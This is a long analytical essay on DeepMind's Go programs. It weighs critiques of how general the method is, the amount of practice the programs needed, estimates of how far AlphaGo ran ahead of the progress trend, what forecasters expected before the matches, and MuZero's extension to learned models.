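Karpathy's list suggests that the method will have trouble with tasks such as driving, medical diagnosis and most work with robots. Irpan drew up a similar list by looking for what the successes of deep reinforcement learning had in common. In early 2018, he could find only two practical uses of it, both at Google. One was controlling data centre cooling, which *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* had used as evidence of generality. Irpan thought cooling probably met the same conditions as Go, since earlier work had shown that a neural network could accurately predict a data centre's energy efficiency. That gave the algorithm something like a simulator to practise on.

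But a list of conditions present when the method succeeded doesn't show which ones it needed. Within five months, DeepMind showed that Karpathy's last condition was unnecessary by publishing AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Determinism wasn't essential to self-play either. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a backgammon program that practised against itself and reached the level of human experts despite the dice.

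Self-play also worked for the poker program Libratus, which had to cope with hidden cards, but Libratus used a different algorithm from AlphaGo's. Quanta Magazine reports that in January 2017, it finished $1.7 million ahead of four professional players after a 20-day competition. Irpan points out that it didn't use deep reinforcement learning. It used counterfactual regret minimisation, which repeatedly shifts a strategy towards the actions that would have done better in earlier rounds.

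Irpan himself says that none of the conditions on his list is strictly required, though a task becomes easier the more of them it meets. In one of his examples, which doesn't involve games, researchers used reinforcement learning to design neural networks, with the accuracy of each finished network as the reward. After 12,800 attempts, which is very few for this type of learning, they had designs as good as the best existing ones. The reward was precise and hard to cheat, and even a small improvement in a design raised it.

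Engineers can also try to give a problem the properties of a game. Quanta Magazine mentions Foldit, an online game in which people fold proteins and score points for stable structures. A program could practise in the same way by trying to beat its own best score. The objection that DeepMind's method only suits board games is therefore too strong. It is more accurate to say that the method needs attempts that take few resources and a reliable way to score them. How much this limits the method depends on how many useful tasks have those features or can be given them. Experiments that remove the conditions one at a time are a better guide to this than the list.

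### Marcus on what DeepMind built in

Karpathy's list describes the game, but critics also asked how much of the programs' ability came from their designers. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018), a cognitive scientist at New York University, challenges DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*. He thinks children are born with a lot of mental structure and asks whether AI systems need something similar.

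He writes the question as a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for the algorithms a system starts with, r for the formats it uses to represent things, k for its starting knowledge and e for its experience. For a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero. The system might start with only a rule for adjusting its weights after a reward, and would learn everything else from experience.

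DeepMind gave its programs most of the things that Marcus names, including the rules, the layout of the board, the tree search and, in AlphaGo Zero's case, the use of symmetry. He adds that people had to decide to remove the symmetry for chess, where it would have done harm. He also counts the team's expertise. Most of the AlphaGo Zero paper's 17 authors knew Go well, one of them was Fan Hui, and ten had worked on the 2016 paper.

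Convolution is the least obvious item. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every point on the board, so a pattern the network learns in one corner is immediately available in the others. In AlphaGo Zero, most layers compute 256 new numbers for each point from the 256 at that point and at each of the eight around it. That takes 9 × 256 × 256 weights, or about 590,000. A layer that connected every input to every output separately would need (361 × 256)² weights, or about 8.5 billion. The blog post *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* (2017) calculates the ratio, which is about 14,500 to 1. A network without convolution would have to learn from its games much of what the designers supplied by sharing the weights.

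The same post suggests that the first AlphaGo needed some of its hand-made features only because its network was too shallow. Each layer passes information one point further across the board, so about a dozen layers can't carry it from one side to the other. Features that described ladders and long chains of stones made up for this. AlphaGo Zero's 40 or 80 layers can carry the information that far without such features. If this is right, DeepMind replaced some built-in knowledge of Go with a better network design, and the program didn't get less help overall.

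Marcus supports his argument by comparing AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier Atari program. That program was closer to a blank slate because it had no built-in rules, didn't use tree search or symmetry, and represented the game only through the pixels, the score and the joystick positions. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried it on Go and failed without reporting it. He has no evidence for this, but his main inference doesn't depend on it. If the Atari program can't master Go without changes, which seems very likely, some of AlphaGo Zero's strength must come from the structure that the Atari program lacked.

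He concludes that the Go programs illustrate "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". He partly approves of them because they combine a neural network with tree search, a traditional technique for working with symbols, and he had long argued for such combinations.

### Whether the built-in parts are specific to Go

Marcus is right that "tabula rasa" was an exaggeration, but it's less clear that this makes the results weaker evidence about deep learning. Convolution came from image recognition and tree search works in many games, so neither is knowledge about Go. People also start life with a lot of structure, as Marcus insists, and that doesn't stop them from being general. The important question is how much new structure engineers have to add for each new task.

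*AlphaGo Zero: an analysis*, a post dated 3 December 2017, argued that Go was special because its board suits convolution so well, and predicted that most games would need carefully designed networks. Two days later, DeepMind released the AlphaZero preprint, in which the same network design succeeded at chess and shogi. Those games are still played on a grid, so the prediction may still hold for games without one. But chess was a fair test, because its pieces follow much more arbitrary rules than Go stones.

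The post also calls AlphaGo Zero's algorithm "far from a drop-in algorithm", because many of its settings depend on each other. The right amount of random noise, for example, depends on the board size and the number of simulations. AlphaZero weakened this objection too, since DeepMind changed few settings between games.

Marcus, who wrote his paper after seeing the AlphaZero results, accepts that they suggest the method may work for any two-player game with fixed rules, discrete moves, no chance and no hidden information. He expects it to work less well the more a task differs from such games. His examples of harder games include Civilization, which requires investment decisions under uncertainty, and Diplomacy, in which players must form alliances. He thinks that different kinds of task will probably need their own built-in parts, such as operations on sentence structure for language and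 geometric concepts for understanding scenes.

In a debate with Yann LeCun in October 2017, Marcus listed ten things he thought an AI system might need from the start, including representations of objects, a notion of cause and effect, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, replied that none of them had to be innate. Marcus reports that LeCun's own early work on convolution started from the premise that networks need built-in knowledge of a task to generalise well.

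The disagreement is easier to settle for individual items than as a whole. Large language models, which are neural networks trained mainly to predict text, now handle language very well without any built-in operations on sentence structure. This counts against Marcus's prediction about language but doesn't refute his broader point, because people designed those networks too, and he never claimed to know exactly which parts would be necessary. He calls the positive half of his argument the weaker one, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many tasks.

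Marcus also thought that a Go program might have to start training again to play on a board of a different size. That is true of DeepMind's programs but not of the approach in general. Wu trained KataGo's network on several board sizes at once, and it can play on all of them. However, the network learned this by training on those sizes, whereas a person who has only played on the full board can play sensibly on a smaller one.

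Marcus remains sceptical about AGI. He predicts that it won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that there will be many more demonstrations of household robots than products in 2026. By his own count, 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 came true. These forecasts are weak evidence about his 2018 argument, because someone who thinks AI needs only more computing power and data, not innate knowledge, could also expect AGI to arrive after 2027.

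### Narrow systems and mistaken impressions of competence

Brundage raised a different objection, that progress towards general methods doesn't imply much progress towards general systems. He wanted researchers to define levels of generality for the trained systems themselves.

Marcus gives examples of how narrow the Go programs are even within Go. A human player can say whether a position is symmetrical or has more black stones than white, and can deliberately lose territory if asked. AlphaGo Zero can do none of this, because it only outputs probabilities for moves and a forecast of the winner.

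Most people would find it strange if a human champion couldn't answer such questions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thinks this reaction leads people to overestimate AI. When we watch a person do one task well, we estimate what else they can do, and we are usually right. Such estimates fail for machines, which can be excellent at one task without having any of the abilities that normally go with it. Brooks (2017) describes this mistake as confusing performance with competence. He had made the same argument using chess as an example in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015).

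Even within a single game, a program that does well against the opponent it trained with may play worse against others. Irpan and his colleagues trained a program on a simple two-player game with a known perfect strategy. The program did very well against the perfect opponent it practised with, but it played worse against one that made mistakes. It had learned how to deal with one opponent's moves rather than how to play the game in general. In another experiment that Irpan describes, researchers trained pairs of programs to play laser tag. Programs from the same pair chased and shot at each other, but a program from one pair did badly against a program from another, although the training runs differed only in the random numbers they started from.

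Brooks's warning is a good answer to anyone who thought AlphaGo must understand strategy the way a military general does, but not to Yudkowsky, who never made that inference. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI, and that people obviously do something it doesn't. He claimed that people could learn how powerful and widely applicable the algorithms are before anyone finds the missing ingredient that makes a system general.

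Another reply is that many narrow systems might add up to a general one. A computer can run a chess program, a Go program and a translation program, and another program could choose between them. The combined system would have many skills, but none would help with a task its builders hadn't thought of. DeepMind's method required writing each new game's rules into a simulator and running thousands of chips for hours or days. A person can learn the rules of a new game in a few minutes and play it badly but sensibly straight away.

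The best reply is that Brundage's distinction is correct but the gap is not large. A training procedure produces a narrow system when the training task is narrow. If engineers give the same procedure a large variety of tasks, the easiest way for a network to do well may be to learn something the tasks have in common. *Reward is enough* relies on this idea. The board-game results neither directly support it nor count against it.

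### How Brooks's view has changed

Brooks thought in 2017 that AGI was possible in principle but much further away than most commentators believed. One of his reasons was that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He used this to argue that AI systems were a long way from improving themselves.

That example is now out of date, since language models routinely read and write much longer programs. By January 2025, Brooks was saying that the world was not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). This claim is weaker and concerns the economy rather than what a program can understand. Brooks also denied that AI was about to replace scientists or most drivers. According to Wladawsky-Berger, confusing performance with competence is still one of the errors most relevant to the current excitement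 about AI.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) includes a section on what had surprised Brooks and what he had missed eight years before. About six months later, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the long tables in which he had tracked his original forecasts, partly because many things had gone in directions that no one had expected. This doesn't undermine his general warning, which doesn't depend on any date. But that warning was never a forecast of what machines would be unable to learn, and his most concrete claim of that sort was wrong within a decade.

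### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The distinction between methods and systems does not settle how to measure generality. François Chollet, a deep learning researcher then at Google, proposed an answer in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were.

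Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise a system's score by giving it more built-in knowledge or more training data, without making it better at dealing with anything new.

Suppose three programs reach the same Elo rating at Go. The first two start with only the rules of the game, but the first plays five million games and the second plays 40,000. The third plays 1,000 games, but its designers have written thousands of expert rules into it. The Elo rating doesn't reflect these differences. On Chollet's measure, the second program is clearly more intelligent than the first, because it reached the same rating from the same starting knowledge with much less experience. The third program's low number of games isn't impressive until someone has worked out how much of its skill came from the expert rules.

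By Chollet's definition, a finished chess network has almost no intelligence, because it acquires no new skills. AlphaZero's training procedure does acquire skills, and it learned three games with few changes. But it needed millions of practice matches for each, and the three games were similar in structure. AlphaZero would therefore get some credit for range and very little for efficiency.

Chollet had expressed a simpler version of this doubt to Quanta Magazine in 2018, before he wrote the paper. He said he would be careful not to overestimate the significance of playing these games, since people are not very good at them. He added that simple, specialised tools can still achieve a lot.

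François Chollet's view predicts that systems which get their skill from enormous amounts of practice will do badly on unfamiliar tasks when given only a few examples. "On the Measure of Intelligence" introduced a set of visual puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, to test this. In each puzzle, the solver must work out a new rule from a handful of examples.

A critic can accept Chollet's definition and still doubt that it measures what matters most. The benefits and dangers of an AI system depend on what it can do, and an inefficient learner may become very capable if it gets enough practice. Efficiency becomes important when a system meets a situation its developers couldn't prepare it for, or when practice is slow or expensive. The weight Chollet's measure deserves therefore depends on how common those cases are in the work an AGI would have to do.

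### How much practice the programs needed

Nobody has counted how many games of Go a professional plays in a lifetime, but two rough guesses are fairly close. The LessWrong commenter's figure of 40,000 hours gives 40,000 games at an hour each. In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. For reference, they suggested that Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo a hundred million.

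The survey question is useful because it distinguishes beating a top Go player from doing so with a human amount of practice. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol by the time of the survey, but the researchers' median estimate was that AI would take more than another decade to do the same with a human amount of practice. Experts could therefore be impressed by AlphaGo and still think that AI was not close to matching a large part of what Lee Sedol could do.

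The table converts the programs' self-play into human terms, using 40,000 games as one career.

| Program | Self-play games | Equivalent careers |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | About 120 |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 29 million | About 725 |
| AlphaZero, Go (*Science* figure) | 140 million | 3,500 |

Other kinds of reinforcement learning were just as wasteful at the time. Irpan cites Rainbow DQN, a DeepMind program from 2017 that needed 18 million frames to match human scores on a typical Atari game. At 60 frames per second, that's about 83 hours of play, whereas most people pick up an Atari game within minutes. The previous best program had needed 70 million frames, and the original DQN still hadn't matched human scores after 200 million.

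The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* explains part of the difference with a story. A friend teaches you the legal moves of a board game but refuses to tell you what they mean or how to win, and you have never played any game before. After weeks of continuous play and thousands of losses, you barely manage a win. People don't learn like this, because they can ask what the goal is and already know a great deal about games and the world.

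The story also suggests that comparing AlphaGo Zero with one professional isn't quite fair. A young player learns from teachers, books and the recorded games of earlier masters, but AlphaGo Zero had to discover everything in those books for itself. It would be better to compare it with all the people who developed the game, as Yudkowsky did in his reply about the centuries humans had needed.

His reply looks stronger if we measure learning in games rather than days. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played about as many games as 120 players would in their careers. Go must have had many times that number of dedicated players over the centuries, so the program reached a higher level in far fewer games than all of them combined. People learned in parallel and passed on only part of what they knew, so as a group they also learned inefficiently.

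The size of the gap between AlphaGo Zero and an individual player also depends on whether it is measured in hours, games or positions. The program's first run included about nine years of thinking time, or roughly 82,000 hours, which is only about twice the 40,000 hours in the commenter's estimate. The program played many more games in that time because it played very fast. But it also ran 1,600 simulations for each move, more than a trillion in total, and no human could examine nearly as many positions in the same time.

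This doesn't make the method workable for tasks in which practice is slow, such as surgery or business negotiation. Irpan argues that researchers can ignore efficiency in games but not in most real settings.

One of his suggestions for reducing the problem was to train a network on human examples first and use reinforcement learning only for fine-tuning, so that trial and error starts from reasonable behaviour instead of random moves. He noted that the first AlphaGo had worked this way. DeepMind had since dropped the human games because Go didn't need them, but the older method might be more useful in a field where practice is hard to get.

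## How far ahead of the trend the Go programs were

Yudkowsky cited the Go programs as a case of AI jumping ahead of its trend, and Christiano agreed that they were years ahead. Calculations from much the same data range from one year behind the trend to eleven years ahead of it, depending on which program one takes and what one compares it with.

### Progress before AlphaGo

Go players measure strength in ranks. Amateurs start at about 30 kyu, work down to 1 kyu, and then climb from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Among amateurs, the weaker player needs a head start of about one stone for each rank of difference to make the game even. Professional ranks are much closer together.

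*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected the available data on computer Go nearly two years before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, and found that the best programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. The early figures are partly guesswork, because programs rarely played in human tournaments. Progress was uneven. In an annual contest against strong teenagers, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and didn't change over another three years.

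The later data are better, because programs could earn ranks by playing people on KGS, an online Go server. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a blog post, lists Zen19, a leading program, at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012.

Faster computers accounted for roughly half of the long-run progress. Grace estimates that doubling a program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, and that each further doubling added less.

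Several people extrapolated this trend before AlphaGo existed. According to Brundage, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita did so in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, a year later than he predicted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed a similar rate of progress in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but thought programs might need about another decade to beat the world champion. A poster in the 2011 forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* had also guessed ten years.

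The forecasts probably differ so much because it wasn't clear how many stones separated a good amateur program from the world champion. Progress on KGS also slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would have predicted a later date if he had redone his calculation.

Christiano's later figures suggest a date in between. He put the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four or five stones above the programs of 2012, and the best humans another one or two stones above that. At one stone a year, programs would have caught up with the best humans between 2017 and 2019, one to three years after AlphaGo beat Lee.

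### Adjusting for hardware, data and team size

Brundage argued in 2016 that a fair comparison also has to account for the resources DeepMind put into the project. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo's Elo rating rose from about 2,200 (amateur level) with 48 processors and one GPU to well over 3,000 (professional level) with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. The gain is about what Grace's estimate implies, since going from one GPU to 280 takes about eight doublings.

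The other Go programs ran on much less hardware than AlphaGo. Brundage found none that used more than about 36 processors. The only one he knew of that used GPUs was Facebook's Darkforest, whose largest version had 64 GPUs and 8 processors. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading commercial programs. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the published comparison suggested.

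DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people and a large collection of human games. Darkforest had only one or two developers, yet it gained two or three ranks within a few months and reached 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly using neural networks. So Go programs were already improving faster when DeepMind announced its result.

One weakness of this adjustment is that it assumes the older programs could have made good use of the same hardware. In Grace's data, the program Pachi gained less from extra computing power on a cluster of separate machines than on a single machine. If Crazy Stone had the same problem, part of DeepMind's achievement was building a program that could use hundreds of GPUs. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's to test this.

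Whether to adjust for hardware depends on the question. Adjusting makes sense for measuring how much better DeepMind's algorithm was, but not for judging whether one rich laboratory could leave everyone else behind, because its money and staff are part of the reason it could. Without any adjustment, the gap was large. In June 2016, Zen beat a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap, which *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (Uberdude, 2016) describes as a first for a commercially available program. AlphaGo had beaten a 9-dan professional without a handicap three months earlier.

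### Christiano's calculation

The most detailed attempt to measure the jump in years comes from the 2021 chat between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's best program was 7 to 10 stones above the trend. He attributed about three of those stones to extra computing power and arrived at a lead of five or six years.

He then repeated the calculation in Elo points:

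1. DeepMind's best program was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012.
2. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so 3,200 points represent 16 years of progress.
3. DeepMind needed only five years, from 2012 to 2017, so the program was 11 years ahead.

He subtracted at least two years from this because the program played on better hardware, and a little more because self-play exaggerates differences between strong programs. That left seven to nine years. In a later note, he raised his best guess to about ten, which is above that range, but didn't show how he got there.

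Christiano calls the program AlphaZero, but he cites the AlphaGo Zero paper for its rating, and the numbers fit AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, so a program 3,200 points weaker would be rated about 1,985. That agrees with Brundage's observation that an AlphaGo rated 2,200 was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen.

The same method works for the earlier versions of AlphaGo. The table starts from 1,985 points in 2012 and adds 200 points for each calendar year.

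| Program | Rating | Trend for that year | Lead in points | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version (2015) | 3,144 | 2,585 | 559 | About 3 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version (2016) | 3,739 | 2,785 | 954 | About 5 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 | 2,985 | 1,873 | About 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (October 2017) | 5,185 | 2,985 | 2,200 | 11 |

More than half of the final lead therefore came after the Lee Sedol match. In the two matches that surprised people most, the programs were three to five years ahead of the trend, before adjusting for hardware.

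These figures depend on the assumed trend. Grace's trend of one stone a year is equivalent to 230 points a year, using Christiano's figure of 230 points per stone. At that rate, instead of 200 points a year, AlphaGo Zero's lead drops from 11 years to about nine.

They also depend on ratings that are hard to check at the top of the scale. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the Lee Sedol version proves that it was far stronger, but not by how much. With a 1,000-point lead, it would have had about a 73% chance of winning all 100 games, and a larger lead would have made that score more likely.

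The hardware used in play explains only a small part of the lead. If each doubling of computing power adds 100 points, a gain of 3,200 points would take 32 doublings, or a factor of about four billion. Choosing moves without search needs very little computation, and AlphaGo Zero's network still had a rating of 3,055 when it played that way, slightly above the trend for 2017.

DeepMind did, however, use an unusual amount of computing power for training. In a dataset of the computation used to train large AI systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero lie so far above the others that a trend line for the record-setting systems fits much better without them. Part of DeepMind's lead in playing strength therefore came from spending more on training.

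### Whether Christiano chose a convenient measure

Yudkowsky distrusted the first version of this calculation. He suspected that someone had found a measure in hindsight that made the jump look predictable. He asked what a graph of chess progress would look like in pawn handicaps. He also doubted Christiano's statement that AlphaGo Zero was eight stones better than AlphaGo. He wouldn't have been shocked if even a perfect player couldn't beat Lee while giving him a nine-stone handicap.

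Part of this was a misunderstanding. Christiano used "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, not an actual handicap. He also pointed out that the graph of one stone a year predated AlphaGo, so nobody had designed it to make AlphaGo look normal.

Even so, Christiano's estimate nearly doubled when he switched from a rough count of stones to Elo, so Yudkowsky was right that the choice of measure mattered. But Christiano reported the change even though it went against his own side of the argument, which makes it unlikely that he deliberately picked a measure to suit his argument.

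Yudkowsky also wondered whether programs had really been as good as an amateur 5 dan by 2012, or only under special conditions such as short time limits. According to a poster in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), Zen reached 5 dan in very fast games in June 2011 and in slower games in January 2012, so the time limits changed the date by only about half a year.

A more basic problem is that the shape of every such graph depends on the rating scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten describes an alternative rating that predicts results exactly as well as Elo but uses ratios between ratings instead of differences. Progress that looks like a straight line in Elo becomes an exponential curve on this scale, where the second of two successive 400-point Elo gains is ten times as large as the first. Felten prefers Elo because chess officials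 had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI.

Expressing a jump in years avoids some of this difficulty, because the date at which a trend would have reached a certain strength is the same in any units, as long as the trend continues in the same shape. A straight line on Felten's alternative scale would give AlphaGo Zero a far larger lead, but it would not fit the earlier data.

### What forecasters expected

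How much a result surprised people is different from how far it was above the trend. People often confuse the surprise that a program had beaten Fan Hui with the surprise that it went on to beat Lee Sedol.

CNRS News, the magazine of the French national research agency, reported that nobody in AI had expected the Fan Hui result for about another ten years. Brundage knew of no proper survey supporting such claims. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had made a similar prediction, but the games researcher Michael Bowling had told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

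There were also public signs of progress before AlphaGo. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a neural network that Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained on professional games in 2014 beat the older program GNU Go in 86% of games without looking ahead. That December, *MIT Technology Review* predicted in a headline that neural networks would beat the best human players.

The best record of expectations is a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015). It opened on 22 December 2015, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui but before DeepMind announced the win. According to the blog post *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the forecast rose from 30% to 90% after the announcement.

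The result surprised forecasters, but they had not thought it was a decade away. A 30% chance each year would make the event slightly more likely than not within two years.

The second surprise is harder to establish. Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he had agreed with them. A commenter found that just before the match, the forecasts for AlphaGo were about 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus. Both had been fairly stable for weeks.

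Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters, and most people on those sites were not superforecasters. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters, so the average could hide a more sceptical group. Yudkowsky linked to one superforecaster there who had gone from 10% to 5%. Another user on the site mentioned people who were at 60% or more. One pessimist doesn't show what superforecasters thought as a group, so the 20% remains unconfirmed.

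The superforecaster got half of his reasoning right. He thought that Lee was much stronger than Fan Hui, and that AlphaGo would have close to a 1% chance of winning the match if it hadn't improved since October. DeepMind's ratings support this. Brundage put Lee at about 3,500 on the same scale, which would give the October program about an 11% chance in each game and a 1% chance of winning the match.

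He wrongly thought five months was too short to close the gap. The March version, rated 3,739, had about an 80% chance of winning each game, which fits the 4–1 result. It had gained almost 600 points since October, equal to three years of normal progress. Another user had pointed out that DeepMind was unlikely to have chosen such an early date and offered a million-dollar prize if it expected to lose.

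Go players were more sceptical of AlphaGo than the forecasting sites were. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (Uberdude, 2016), a forum poll that began soon after the announcement, 80 of 113 voters expected Lee to win, 23 expected AlphaGo to win and 10 thought it was too close to call. The voters knew how much weaker Fan Hui was than the top players, but knew less about how fast the program was improving.

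Forecasters then changed their minds quickly. After AlphaGo won the first two games, Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* stood at 25%, which implies that Lee had about a 9% chance in each game. He won one of the three. The forecast for Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) was 1%.

The commenter's correction therefore weakens Yudkowsky's claim about the Lee Sedol match, but not his broader claim that AlphaGo surprised informed people. Yudkowsky had already said in the 2021 chat that most of the shock came from the Fan Hui result.

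### The comparison with chess

Progress in chess has been documented better and for longer. Grace found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with hardware again responsible for about half. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, equaled four years of normal progress.

Even that jump was partly due to faster hardware. The Swedish association that compiled the ratings moved to faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, came out. Grace reports that the hardware change alone raised the average program's rating by 120 points. Ratings also jumped on other lists, which had not changed their hardware, so some of the increase came from the new program.

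The Swedish list covers only programs running on standard hardware. It records ordinary progress in chess software well, but it leaves out special projects such as Deep Blue and AlphaZero, which matter most for an argument about one laboratory getting ahead.

AlphaZero led Stockfish in chess by 50 to 100 points, which is one or two years of progress at the usual rate. Nearly the same method put DeepMind about ten years ahead in Go.

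However, a lead that large may not have been possible in chess. Felten explains that a program that plays half its games without a mistake would score at least 25% against a perfect player, assuming the perfect player can do no better than draw those games. A perfect player could then be rated only about 200 points higher. He cites research that puts perfect play at about 3,600 and Stockfish at about 3,400. If those estimates are right, no chess program in 2017 could have been more than four years ahead of the trend, however good its algorithm was. The small lead in chess is therefore weak evidence that big jumps happen only in neglected fields.

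### How long programs stayed within the human range

Grace also measured how long Go programs took to cross the range of human ability. The first program dates from 1968, and programs had passed beginner level by 1987. They became superhuman in 2017, so going from beginner to superhuman play took more than 30 years.

This history became controversial again in 2025 because of a claim in MIRI's essay *The Problem* that Go programs had, in effect, gone instantly from being too weak to be good training partners to being far better than any human partner. If AI research went the same way, there might be almost no period in which AI systems were useful assistants but not yet superhuman.

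A reader replied that this was untrue. Zen had reached 5 dan by 2011, which made it stronger than most amateurs, some of whom trained against it. The reader thought that by 2014 it was useful even to aspiring professionals. Lee could probably have beaten the October 2015 version of AlphaGo, and he won a game even against its successor.

The ratings support the reader on each of these points. Programs spent at least four years as strong amateurs, and a few more months between Fan Hui's level and Lee's. But the last stage was very fast compared with chess, where the superforecaster counted nine years between a program's first win against an International Master and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. "Instantly" describes reasonably well how the programs passed the professionals, but it is wrong for Go as a whole.

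### Which measure fits which claim

AlphaGo passed the best humans slightly earlier than the trend implied, perhaps by one to three years, and one forecast from 2011 had expected a program to do so sooner than it happened. AlphaGo's lead over the trend is the relevant figure for a claim about when machines will overtake people.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one project can leave all others behind. The relevant measure is the gap between DeepMind and its nearest rival at the same moment, with hardware and staff included. That gap was several stones in 2016 and wider by the end of 2017. Christiano's estimate of ten years is a reasonable summary of its final size, but it compares DeepMind with a trend line, and the actual rivals may have been above or below that line.

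Brundage's comparison on equal hardware is the right one for judging whether a new idea can produce a sudden jump without much extra investment. It gives the smallest lead for the 2015 program, although it ignores the computing power used in training. The forecasts matter more than any rating for judging whether people will get little warning.

Better data could narrow most of these estimates. The list of matches between people and programs at computer-go.info comes with a warning against drawing conclusions too easily. It would be more useful to play old and new programs against each other on several fixed amounts of hardware, and to also run Crazy Stone and Zen on a large cluster. DeepMind would have to make its versions of AlphaGo available, and every developer would have to report how many people worked on each program and how much computation was used to train it.

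That would settle how much of the lead came from the algorithm, but it could not show what experts would have predicted in 2014 if they had known that Google was about to put 20 people and hundreds of GPUs on the problem. For future cases, Brundage proposed regularly collecting forecasts for different levels of effort, data and hardware.

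## Whether the method works outside the conditions of Go

DeepMind's lead in Go is weak evidence about AGI if its method only works in games like Go. From 2019 on, researchers tried related methods on problems that lacked some of the conveniences critics had listed, such as a perfect simulator or full information. Their systems contained no language model, so they learned mostly from practice.

### Planning without the rules

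In MuZero, which DeepMind published in November 2019, a neural network replaces the rules that AlphaZero's search relied on. It has three parts:

1. The representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a set of numbers called the hidden state.
2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
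3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value, much like AlphaZero's network.

The search applies the representation function once, to the real position, and then uses the dynamics function to move down the tree. To train the network, DeepMind takes a sequence from a recorded game and runs the dynamics function through five of its moves. After each move, DeepMind compares the predicted policy with the search's visit shares at that point in the game, and the predicted value and reward with what actually happened.

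The hidden state only has to support good predictions of policy, value and reward, so it can leave out everything else about the board or the screen. This reduces the problem of small simulator errors building up, because errors in irrelevant details don't matter.

*Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041%, where 100% is the level of a human tester. The previous best program had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

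MuZero's learned model was more useful in Go than in Atari. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with AlphaZero's perfect simulator, even at 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. The researchers suspect the model was less accurate there.

MuZero still needs a list of the legal moves in the current position, though not in the later positions it reaches in its search. It also plays its training games in the real environment, which applies the rules for it. It used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, more than ten years of play at 60 frames per second. A version that searched old games again to get fresh training targets scored 731% with 200 million frames, about 39 days of play.

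MuZero therefore shows that engineers don't have to program the rules into the search, which Marcus had counted as built-in knowledge, but it doesn't show that a program can do without huge amounts of practice. The original version assumed that each action has only one possible result and didn't handle hidden information. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites later work that extended MuZero to chance events and used it in video compression.

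### Hidden information and long games

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are video games in which players act in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. AlphaZero's search starts from the current position, which a program playing these games doesn't fully know. Neither OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, nor DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, used tree search. Like AlphaZero, both had a policy and a value forecast and trained against copies of themselves. Their policies had no search to imitate, so training made an action more likely if it led to a better result than the value forecast.

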